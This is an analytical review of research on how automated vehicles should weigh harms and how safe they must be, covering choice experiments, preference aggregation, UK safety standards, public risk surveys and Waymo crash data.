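Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used a choice experiment to build an "ethical goal function", a formula an AV could use to score the outcomes of its possible actions. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and discarded answers from two who failed attention or consistency checks. Of the participants, 78% were students and 80% were aged 18 to 24. Only 8% travelled mainly by car. The others mostly cycled, walked or took public transport, so they would usually encounter an AV from outside the vehicle.

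The experiment had six attributes with four levels each: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's manoeuvre, and environmental harm. Gros and colleagues call the age attribute "fair innings", after the idea that everyone should have the chance of a full life. Participants in earlier studies rated the first five attributes as the most relevant and suggested the sixth themselves. Delay was on the team's longer list but was left out of the experiment, so the results can't be used to decide how long a car should wait behind a bicycle.

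Six attributes with four levels allow 4,096 possible outcomes. Software selected 30 questions, and each participant answered 24 of them, drawn at random. Every question described two actions in words and offered a third option in which the car took no action. In 12 "critical" questions both actions led to a severe injury or a death. In the other 18 they led to a minor injury or none. The team fitted a separate logit model to each kind, and these are the weights for the critical questions:

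| Attribute | Weight of each level |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury 0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; victim of outside factors, such as a push, −1.47 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over 0; 50 to 70 −0.33; 20 to 49 −1.77; child −1.30 |
| Legality of the manoeuvre | legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate infraction −1.24; severe violation −1.87 |
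| Environmental harm | minimal 0; low 0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

Only the difference between the weights for severe injury and death, 1.15, affects predictions about which action people choose. Both actions in a critical question always involved either a severe injury or a death, so adding the same amount to both weights would change no prediction. The positive weight for severe injury therefore doesn't mean that participants liked severe injuries.

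A worked example shows how the weights combine. Under option A, the car stays within the law and severely injures someone who had no responsibility for the danger. Under option B, it commits a severe violation, such as running a red light, and kills someone who was fully responsible. Both options cause severe trauma, and the victims' ages and the environmental damage are the same, so those two attributes drop out. Ignoring the constants that the model adds to each option,

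V(A) = 0.45 − 1.54 − 1.89 + 0 = −2.98

V(B) = −0.70 − 1.54 + 0 − 1.87 = −4.11

P(A) = exp(−2.98) / [exp(−2.98) + exp(−4.11)] ≈ 0.76

Option A gains 1.15 from the less serious injury and 1.87 from being legal, and loses 1.89 because its victim did nothing wrong. The model therefore predicts that about 76% of participants would choose A.

If B's manoeuvre is legal too, its score rises to −2.24 and the prediction reverses, so that 68% would rather kill the person who caused the danger than severely injure the one who didn't. Few people would guess this from knowing that participants cared most about physical harm, and a regulator would want to ask the public directly before letting a car act on the prediction.

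A car that used the goal function would also be more extreme than the participants. The function always selects the action with the higher score, so the car would always do what 68% of participants would choose.

In the non-critical questions, participants put a lot of weight on psychological harm. The step from moderate distress to severe trauma lowered an option's score by 1.46, compared with 0.55 in the critical questions. (According to one passage in the paper, the effect was stronger in critical cases, but the paper's tables show the opposite.) The size of the weights also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it is safer to compare weights within one model. In the non-critical model, going from no distress to severe trauma lowered the score by 2.01, nearly twice as much as going from no injury to a minor one. That seems reasonable, since the examples were post-traumatic stress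 disorder or depression for severe trauma and a small fracture for a minor injury.

### How far to trust the numbers

The goal function groups actions by severity of harm before it uses any of these weights. If one action leads to no more than a minor injury and the other to a severe injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one, regardless of the law, the victim's responsibility or any other factor. The function compares the actions' scores only when both fall in the same severity group.

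No question mixed the two groups, so no participant faced a choice to which this rule applied. Gros and colleagues kept the groups apart because physical harm had dominated the answers in a ten-person pilot study, and they expected mixed questions to reveal little about the other attributes. This is a reasonable way to measure the smaller weights, but it means that the researchers built the priority of safety into the function without measuring it.

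The rule of putting physical harm first may well match what most people think. When the team asked afterwards which attributes an AV should always take into account, every participant named physical harm. This supports always counting harm, which is a weaker requirement than always putting it first. Krügel came closer to measuring the missing trade-off by asking a representative sample of Germans to choose manoeuvres in interactive pictures of traffic. Their choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions.

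Some of the weights are in an odd order. According to the table, participants objected more to a minor infraction, such as briefly entering a bus lane, than to speeding through a residential area. They also objected more to harming someone between 20 and 49 than to harming a child. The study's design is a more likely explanation for this order than participants' actual views.

Adding participants gives a more precise estimate of the share who choose A in each question, but it doesn't add questions. The 12 critical questions produce 12 such shares, which are too few to determine the table's 14 separate differences between levels. The missing information could come only from people who rejected both actions, and rejections made up 3.4% of the answers in the whole study. For comparison, *Climate adaptation through farmer choice*, which asked farmers in coastal Bangladesh about rice varieties,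 put the minimum for its five attributes at 20 choice observations and used 24 questions.

With so few questions, attributes inevitably vary together, so it is hard to tell from the model which of them people were reacting to. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of critical weights with correlations stronger than 0.8. They interpret some correlations as moral connections participants made, such as between severe trauma and a victim's responsibility. I think these correlations are more likely to come from which levels happened to appear together than from a shared moral theory.

 

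They then dropped or merged the most entangled weights, including the one for a moderate infraction, which left about 14 parameters in each model. To test these simpler models, they ran five rounds, each time fitting the models to four fifths of the answers and predicting the rest. Excluding rejections, the predictions were right 63.8% of the time, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6% across rounds.

A coin would score 50%. A more useful comparison is with the best score that any single set of weights could achieve, which depends on how much people agree. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

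alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The participants' alpha was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. If participants chose A and B about equally often overall, two who answered the same question would have agreed a little under 65% of the time.

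One set of weights makes the same prediction for everybody, so it is wrong about whoever is in the minority on each question. With an alpha of 0.29, this limits any such model to roughly 77% accuracy. The score of 63.8% is therefore better than it looks, but it could still improve. Much of the remaining error comes from real disagreement, even among people of similar age at one university, so no shared formula can remove it.

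The answers to the direct questions are also hard to reconcile with the weights. Only 13% of participants said that an AV should always consider legality, and 21% said it never should, yet in the critical model a severe violation counted about as much as the victim's innocence. The choices may have revealed a concern that people don't report, and revealing such concerns is one of the main arguments for the method. Or people who had to choose between two terrible outcomes may have used the law as a tie-breaker. Gros and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It is a good one because it shows that an engineer can turn answers into a working formula, but these particular numbers should not be used in cars.

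### Korean car buyers

*Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people weighed crash ethics against other things buyers consider. The researchers surveyed 1,032 Korean respondents about AVs that differed in five ways: whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians, who was responsible for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and the price. They used a mixed logit model, which estimates how weights vary between people instead of assuming that everyone has the same weights, as ordinary logit does.

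Whom the car protected had no significant effect on its appeal. A lower accident probability made a car much more attractive, and so did making the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the driver. Bonnefon and colleagues had found a large gap between people's willingness to buy protective and self-sacrificing cars, but their respondents had been thinking about little besides that difference. The Korean result suggests that the gap shrinks when people can also compare price, liability and the chance of an accident.

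Koreans may care whom a car protects even though their average preference was close to zero. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver. If other respondents leaned the opposite way, the two preferences could cancel out in the average. The experiment also asked people to choose as customers, and they might have answered differently as pedestrians.

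### One set of weights from many people

Gros and colleagues fitted one model to all their participants' answers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, estimated each person's weights before combining them. They used 18,254,285 answers that 1,303,778 people gave on the Moral Machine website, and described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. Their model resembles logit, except that the random part of utility follows a normal distribution.

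In principle, a car facing an unavoidable crash could then hold an election. Each person's model would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule would pick the winner. But a car has a split second and can't consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged everyone's weights in advance:

average β = (β of person 1 + β of person 2 + … + β of person N) / N

where N is the number of people. The car scores each outcome with the average weights and takes the highest. The system is a last resort, for cases in which the car has no technical way out and the law doesn't settle what to do.

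The team tested the shortcut on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing its choices with the results of simulated elections. The elections used the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

Those figures are impressive for the averaging step, but they don't show that the car would do what the real people wanted, because the voters in the simulated elections were themselves models, each fitted to about 14 answers. In a separate test on artificial voters, whose true preferences the researchers knew, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few. They point to a later project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, where many participants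 answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

A theorem in the paper also seems to settle which voting rule to use. With a single averaged model, the option with the highest score is an acceptable winner under any rule that meets two mild conditions: moving an option up in voters' rankings never hurts it, and the rule treats all options alike. The Borda count and counting only first choices both qualify.

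But the theorem applies only after the averaging, and the preferences of real majorities can be less orderly. For example, three equally large groups might be choosing among three driving styles for a town's robotaxis, one fast, one smooth, and one that leaves a wide clearance around cyclists.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commuters** | Fast | Smooth | Wide clearance |
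| **Older passengers** | Smooth | Wide clearance | Fast |
| **Cyclists** | Wide clearance | Fast | Smooth |

Commuters and cyclists prefer fast to smooth, so fast wins that vote by two to one. Commuters and older passengers prefer smooth to wide clearance, and older passengers and cyclists prefer wide clearance to fast. Every style therefore loses to another by two to one, although each group has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. If the town votes on two styles and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can decide the result. Wide clearance wins if the first vote is between fast and smooth, but fast wins if the first vote is between smooth and wide clearance.

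Averaging removes the cycle by giving each style a single score. Suppose commuters score the styles 10, 5 and 0, in their order of preference, while older passengers and cyclists each score theirs 6, 5 and 4. Fast then averages 6.3, smooth 5 and wide clearance 3.7. Fast wins because the commuters' scores are further apart, even though two thirds of the town prefer wide clearance to fast driving.

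This would be fair if the commuters cared more, but weights from a choice model also grow when people answer more consistently, so the commuters might just have been more decisive. Noothigattu and colleagues give a similar warning about a study of kidney donation. If people favour a young patient over an old one nine times out of ten, society doesn't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much.

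Averaging produces fixed weights, so each option's score depends only on its own features, and removing one option cannot change how the others rank. This matters for a car because its options change constantly. Under the Borda count, the winner can change when a losing option disappears. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x beats y by 6 points to 5, but if u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 to 2. A planner that used the Borda count might therefore abandon a manoeuvre because another one, which it would not have chosen anyway, had become impossible. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) develops the theory of such voting rules further, and its intended uses include brake failures and kidney exchanges.

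Minorities may have less reason to like the method. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how fair averaging is in a simplified population where the members of each group agree with one another. It argues that averaging's problems don't simply disappear when members of the same group disagree.

Averaging people's weights can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Suppose a town has 70 drivers and 30 cyclists. Each driver gives a minute of delay a weight of −3 and a close pass −1, while each cyclist gives them −1 and −3. Drivers would accept a close pass to save more than 20 seconds, and cyclists only to save more than three minutes. The average weights are −2.4 for a minute of delay and −1.6 for a close pass, so the car would make a close pass to save more than 40 seconds. The two groups disagree whenever the saving is between 20 seconds and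 three minutes, and the car does what the cyclists prefer only when it is below 40 seconds. If the possible savings are spread evenly over that range, the cyclists get their way in one-eighth of the disputes, although they are 30% of the population.

A majority vote would be worse for the cyclists, who would lose every time. The town could instead give each group equal weight, which would move the threshold to one minute, or set a minimum passing distance that no amount of saved time can override. The town can't use the survey to choose among these arrangements, because the drivers and cyclists answered questions only about passing, not about how much each group's answers should count.

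## What people mean by safe

When researchers ask how an AV should drive, almost everyone wants it to be safe. But people use the word "safe" to mean at least six things:

- fewer deaths and injuries overall
- no group of road users worse off
- few near-misses
- driving that follows the rules
- driving that others can predict
- feeling safe, in the car or near it

A fleet of AVs can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 10 of them cyclists. After AVs replace the drivers, deaths fall to 60 a year, but 15 of those killed are cyclists, because the software is bad at predicting when a bicycle will swerve around a pothole. The AVs have made the city's roads safer overall but 50% more dangerous for cyclists.

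Casualty figures don't include near-misses. A car with very fast reactions could approach every crossing at full speed and brake at the last moment. It might never hit anyone, but pedestrians would often jump back to get out of its way.

Following traffic rules can also lead to deaths. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues describe an ambulance taking a patient to hospital through heavy traffic. Many human drivers would mount the kerb or straddle a solid line to let it through. A car that always obeys traffic law would stay where it is, and the patient might die because of the delay.

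Obeying traffic laws can even make a car less predictable. Where nearly everyone rolls slowly through a stop sign, the driver behind may not expect a car to stop completely. A predictable car can still be frightening, for example to a cyclist who knows that AVs always pass with the same narrow gap.

People can feel more or less safe than they are. Zhang and colleagues note that AVs sense and react differently from people, so a manoeuvre that is safe for the car may look like a near-miss to a human. Passengers can also feel safe enough to fall asleep in a taxi whose driver is struggling to stay awake.

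### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without AVs. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) used six deliberative workshops to find out how the public understands "careful and competent".

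The 84 participants came from Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. In each place the researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants talked about their local roads, questioned an expert on AVs, discussed figures on deaths and serious injuries, and worked in groups to sort driving scenarios and kinds of safety evidence.

Participants described careful and competent driving by what the driver does, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space, signalling and staying calm. Most knew little about casualty rates and rarely mentioned them until the researchers did. They found the figures useful once they saw them, but the Leicester groups said that good figures alone could not confirm that someone drives carefully. Participants also agreed that finishing a trip without incident is not enough if the driver breaks rules on the way.

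Drivers and non-drivers disagreed about how common such driving is. Most drivers in all three places thought the majority of British drivers met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. They described frequent crashes and impatient motorists, though some wondered whether they remembered bad driving better than good. The casualty figures mostly reinforced people's views. Those who already thought well of drivers found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't found it high.

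Participants wanted AVs to obey the rules strictly and also to show common sense. The Norfolk non-drivers wanted the car to follow the Highway Code with no deviation, but would allow it to break the law to avoid an accident. They also didn't want it to overreact to birds. The Norfolk drivers wanted it to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre requires it, and not to be so cautious that it frustrates everyone else. In Stirling, non-drivers wanted it to go slower than human drivers. A car behind the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines could follow the rules strictly or show common sense, but it is hard to see how it could do both.

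Some participants also wanted the car to have something like intuition, so it could tell from small cues what another road user was about to do. The researchers accept that this is hard to turn into a requirement.

In a survey before the workshops, 33 of 87 respondents (38%) thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging AV safety. Afterwards, 61 of 84 (73%) did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45% to 17%, while the share who rejected the benchmark fell only from 17% to 11%. Agreement that the same standard can apply to humans and AVs rose from 55% to 89%.

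The sample was small and, as the researchers say, not representative. Participants also accepted careful and competent driving as the benchmark only once they understood it as well above average driving, which is where the facilitators' graph placed it. The researchers recommend defining it as the standard of the very best drivers. But it is also the legal benchmark for judging whether a human driver is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). Every motorist is legally expected to meet it, so it can't be a standard that only the best reach. Even after the explanation, some participants in Stirling placed it at the top 5% of drivers, while others thought that half of all drivers met it. The 73% may therefore have endorsed something stricter than the law requires.

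Participants were clearer about whom they would believe. When the researchers asked what evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world data on collisions and injuries. Nobody suggested that companies should set the standard or assess themselves.

### How much safer than a person?

Other researchers have tried to quantify the safety people require. If you ask people directly how many times safer an AV should be, they will probably make up a round number. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used an indirect method with 499 people in China. Each person considered only one type of vehicle, human-driven or self-driving, and rated how acceptable a series of risks were, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people.

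The higher the risk, the fewer people accept it. The team fitted one curve to the answers about human-driven vehicles and another to the answers about AVs, then compared the risks that the same share of people would accept:

required safety ratio = (acceptable risk from human-driven vehicles) ÷ (acceptable risk from AVs)

For deaths, the ratio was between four and five, so respondents implicitly wanted AVs to be that many times as safe as human-driven vehicles. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and found similar results. Half of the Koreans would accept 10 deaths a year per million people from human-driven vehicles, but only 2.2 from AVs. People were less demanding about injuries, for which the average ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

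The absolute numbers are hard to take literally. South Korea's roads killed about 85 people per million each year, more than eight times what half the respondents said they would accept from human drivers. They tolerate that risk because they need to get around. The ratio between the two groups' answers is more credible, since both groups answered the same kind of question and were probably unrealistic in the same way.

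In a follow-up study, Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Perhaps they didn't fully believe the car was as safe as they had been told. If so, people who ask for a safer car are partly asking for better evidence that it is safe.

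In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about an AV and half about a car with a human driver. Only 11% said they would ride in an AV that was 10% safer than the average driver.

The respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. It makes sense for someone who believes this to turn down an AV that is only slightly safer than the average driver. If average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, this person would expect to have 34. An AV that is 10% safer than average would have 90, so this person would expect switching to nearly triple their risk.

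People who thought they drove more safely than an AV were much less willing to ride in it. For an AV that was 75% safer than average, their odds of accepting were less than a quarter of other respondents' odds. Some of this link might come from people setting two similar sliders to similar positions.

Some of these drivers are right. Most people can be safer than the average driver, because a minority who drive drunk, exhausted or recklessly push the average crash rate up. But most people can't be safer than the median driver, so in a second survey Shariff and colleagues asked people where they ranked among American drivers. Respondents still rated themselves far too highly. A third study tried to correct this overconfidence, and the team concluded that it is very hard to overcome. Still, sober and attentive drivers have good reason to want an AV to be safer than the average driver, since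 that average includes drunk drivers.

Overconfidence can't explain all of the demand, because people also held the AV to a higher standard than the human driver. When the car was 75% or 90% safer than average, more respondents would ride in it with a person at the wheel than without one. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs as well as a human. Similarly, in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people blamed an AV more than a human driver for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted it less.

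British polling suggests that many people are still resistant to driverless cars. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) surveyed 2,050 UK adults in March and found that 71% would prefer a taxi with a human driver and 8% a driverless one. A third said that driverless cars have no benefits, a share that rose to half among those aged 65 and over and fell to 18% among those under 35. The benefit people named most often was fewer drunk or dangerous drivers, at 31%. Hardly any of the respondents can have ridden in a driverless taxi, so their answers may change once they have.

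### Should the standard be higher?

Before the 2024 Act, the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three possible standards. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft safety principles, lists them:

1. matching a human who drives competently and carefully
2. matching a human who never causes an accident through their own fault
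3. being safer, taken as a whole, than the average person at the wheel

The first is about how the car behaves, and is closest to how the workshop participants talked. The second is about blame, so a car could meet it and still brake so oddly that other people kept running into it. The third is statistical, so a fleet could meet it while occasionally making mistakes no sober person would make, as long as it drove well enough otherwise to offset them.

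Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. The government of the day proposed the first standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. The Act then let ministers choose a level equivalent to careful and competent driving or a higher one. In June 2026 the department proposed the equivalent level in a draft with ten principles.

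Some respondents to the department's call for evidence thought it unambitious to hold AVs only to the standard we already expect of human drivers, because AVs can look in every direction at once and don't get tired or drunk. They also worried that a low standard would put the public off. An earlier report by DG Cities, one of the organisations behind the workshops, found that raising AV safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase public support.

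The department has several arguments against a higher standard. It could delay AVs, which might save lives. It would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation, which also uses the careful and competent level. One respondent warned that very cautious AVs might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. Industry respondents objected that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent or shown how to measure it.

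The last objection is weaker than it looks, because "careful and competent" has no clear definition either. The department admits that its call for evidence did not produce one.

Delay is a more serious worry. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that allowing AVs in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But saving those lives depends on people using the cars, and only 11% of Shariff and colleagues' respondents said they would ride in one that was 10% safer. A stricter standard would delay the cars but might persuade more people to ride in them. The department would need to estimate both effects to know which is larger, and it doesn't do so in its consultation document.

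The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because Britain has no large driverless fleet to supply the data, and because collisions can be counted only after the cars are on the road. Instead, it relies on how an AV behaves in tests, and expects the roads to become safer if the AV behaves like a careful and competent driver.

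That inference works fairly well for people, because someone who passes a driving test also has years of general experience to draw on when something strange happens. Software could do very well in a test and then fail at something the examiners never thought to include. The Act also requires ministers to monitor the fleet's performance and report on it every year, which should catch some of these failures, though only after they happen.

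### The crash record so far

Most of the evidence about driverless cars on public roads comes from the United States and from one company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Difference from average human drivers |
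|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The Chinese and Korean respondents demanded cars four to five times as safe, which amounts to 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo does better than that when deaths and serious injuries are counted together. Deaths alone are too rare to compare confidently, since the United States has only a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven.

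An independent study also found fewer crashes, though the difference was smaller. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

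Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the institute's result. The independent study uses mileage supplied by Waymo. Other American operators don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

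Some critics, as the Streetsblog headline shows, think the average human driver is too low a bar. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains instead that people expect AVs to be flawless while accepting a deadly human record. Insurance data offer a slightly tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage. But people in new cars can be careless too, and none of these figures compares Waymo with careful and competent drivers alone.

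Self-driving cars have a lower injury rate per crash than human drivers partly because many of them are empty when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared reported crashes from all US operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers, and found nobody inside the AV in 52% of driverless crashes. In one comparison, 28% of the AV crashes injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. The AV figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only AVs with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about two fifths of the gap. Injuries avoided because a car was empty still count for a city trying to reduce casualties, but they don't make the ride safer for a passenger deciding whether to get in.

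A falling crash rate also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the incident rate for American AVs fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the miles they drove rose about 3.3-fold. On those figures, the number of incidents nearly doubled. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. If each AV mile replaced a mile of human driving, total casualties would still go down. But nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard, and at least some of those must be extra traffic.

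Waymo's record is encouraging evidence that its cars don't leave pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists worse off. Its published summary doesn't give separate results for children or wheelchair users, who could face different risks if the software is worse at recognising them.

Waymo's comparison leaves out near-misses. To match the way police record crashes, it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls off, the injury isn't counted, even if the car was driving badly.

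The record has only indirect evidence about predictability. About half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars were rear-end collisions, the crash type for which the company reports its smallest improvement (48%). The AV is usually the one in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, AVs were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. Abrupt braking by the AVs could produce that pattern. Jang found no sign of it in how the AVs were moving at impact, but the data wouldn't include drivers who braked hard behind an AV and stopped just in time.

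Crash statistics include even less information about whether the cars follow the rules or how people feel around them. An AV that won't cross a solid line to let an ambulance pass still has a clean crash record for that trip.

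## Why putting safety first does not settle how to drive

If a designer picks one meaning of "safe", the fewest expected deaths and injuries, and ranks it above everything else, that priority taken literally would keep the car parked, because every trip carries some risk. Many people ask for exactly this ranking, but it answers fewer questions about how an AV should drive than it seems to.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th edition, 2020), a standard university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig consider a self-driving car whose objective is to reach its destination safely. On any road other drivers make mistakes and equipment fails, so "a strict goal of safety requires staying in the garage". The car therefore has to trade progress against the risk of injury. It also has to decide how much it may annoy other drivers and how gently to brake for the passenger's sake.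 Russell and Norvig think designers will find these questions hard to answer in advance.

### The safest car stays parked

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Every trip carries some risk of hurting someone.
2. Driving more slowly usually lowers that risk, and not driving lowers it further.
3. If safety has lexical priority, any gain in safety, however small, outweighs every gain on later goals, including getting anywhere.
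4. So a car that gives safety lexical priority stays parked.
5. People want to travel, and would not accept a car that never moves.
6. So people do not give safety lexical priority. They accept some exchange rate between risk and travel, whether or not they could say what it is.

One specialist whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed also warned, in passing, that a car that must avoid all risk might not move at all.

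The second step has exceptions. A car that crawls along a fast road risks being hit from behind, and another of the specialists wanted AVs to match the speed of surrounding traffic where sticking to the posted limit would be more dangerous. But these exceptions only show that a moving car can be too slow, and they give no safety reason to make the trip in the first place.

A better objection is that parking the AV doesn't stop its owner from travelling. If the AV crashes less often than a human driver, and the owner would otherwise drive, then leaving it in the garage makes the roads more dangerous. This matters a great deal for whether to allow AVs, but it doesn't justify giving safety lexical priority. A car that put safety first in this broader sense would accept only the trips that people would otherwise make by riskier means. It would refuse to take someone to see a friend if the alternative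 was a phone call. On the trips it accepted, it would still drive at the speed that carried the least risk, which is very slow even on an empty residential street.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. People who reject lexical priority need not have a single exchange rate between safety and other goals that holds everywhere. They might accept a risk on a motorway that they would refuse outside a school, or have no settled view at all. They might also want safety to come first up to some point and then stop mattering. The argument does show that something other than safety must sometimes take priority, but an engineer can't work out when from the principle of "safety first".

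### A crossing hidden by a van

The choice comes up even at an ordinary pedestrian crossing. A van parked just before the crossing hides part of the pavement from the AV's sensors. Probably nobody is behind the van, but somebody might be about to step out.

Assume that the car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

distance = (speed × reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

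with the speed in metres per second. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the car covers 4.2 metres before it starts to brake and 5.8 metres while braking, about 10 metres in all. The table also gives the distance for gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, and the time the car takes to cover the 50 metres around the crossing.

| Speed | Stopping distance, hard braking | Stopping distance, gentle braking | Time to cover 50 m |
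|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5 m | 10.5 m | 9 seconds |
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 21.5 m | 6 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 55 m | 3.6 seconds |

Suppose a child steps out when the car is 10 metres away. At 20 km/h, the car stops with almost 5 metres to spare. At 30 km/h, it stops just in time. At 50 km/h, it has 3 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the child at 45 km/h.

On these figures 50 km/h looks reckless, and slowing to 30 km/h adds only 2.4 seconds to the passenger's trip. But if the child steps out 5 metres ahead, even a car travelling at 20 km/h hits them at about 7 km/h. To be able to stop within a metre, the car would have to travel at around 5 km/h, taking 36 seconds to cover a stretch that takes 6 seconds at 30 km/h.

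The slower a car is already going, the more time it loses for each further metre it takes off its stopping distance. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds about 0.2 seconds of travel time for each metre cut. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h adds 0.65 seconds per metre cut, and slowing from 20 to 5 km/h adds 6 seconds. A car that gave safety lexical priority would accept all of these delays. Most people would find the delay too long at some point, though probably not all at the same point.

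A delay of a few seconds per car adds up across a fleet. Suppose a fleet's cars, with one passenger in each, pass a million hidden crossings a day, and slowing from 30 to 20 km/h would prevent one serious injury a year. The extra three seconds at each crossing would add about 304,000 hours of travel time a year, or nearly 35 years for the one injury prevented. If the lower speed prevented a hundred injuries a year, the added travel time would be about 3,000 hours per injury prevented. A designer can't use the stopping-distance formula to decide whether either trade-off is worthwhile.

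Comfort can also conflict with safety. A car that braked only gently would need 21.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, more than twice the distance it needs when braking hard. To stop gently within 10 metres, it would first have to slow to about 19 km/h. It could instead drive at 30 km/h and brake hard only in an emergency, but it will sometimes detect an emergency where there isn't one and subject its passengers to an unnecessary hard stop.

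### Safe enough

Engineers rarely ask for zero risk. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, says zero risk is unachievable in such a complex system and that regulators should define an acceptable level of risk with public participation. United Nations and European Union rules already rest on the "absence of unreasonable risk", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). The review describes the German ordinance as ambiguous because some passages seem to imply that risk can be absent altogether.

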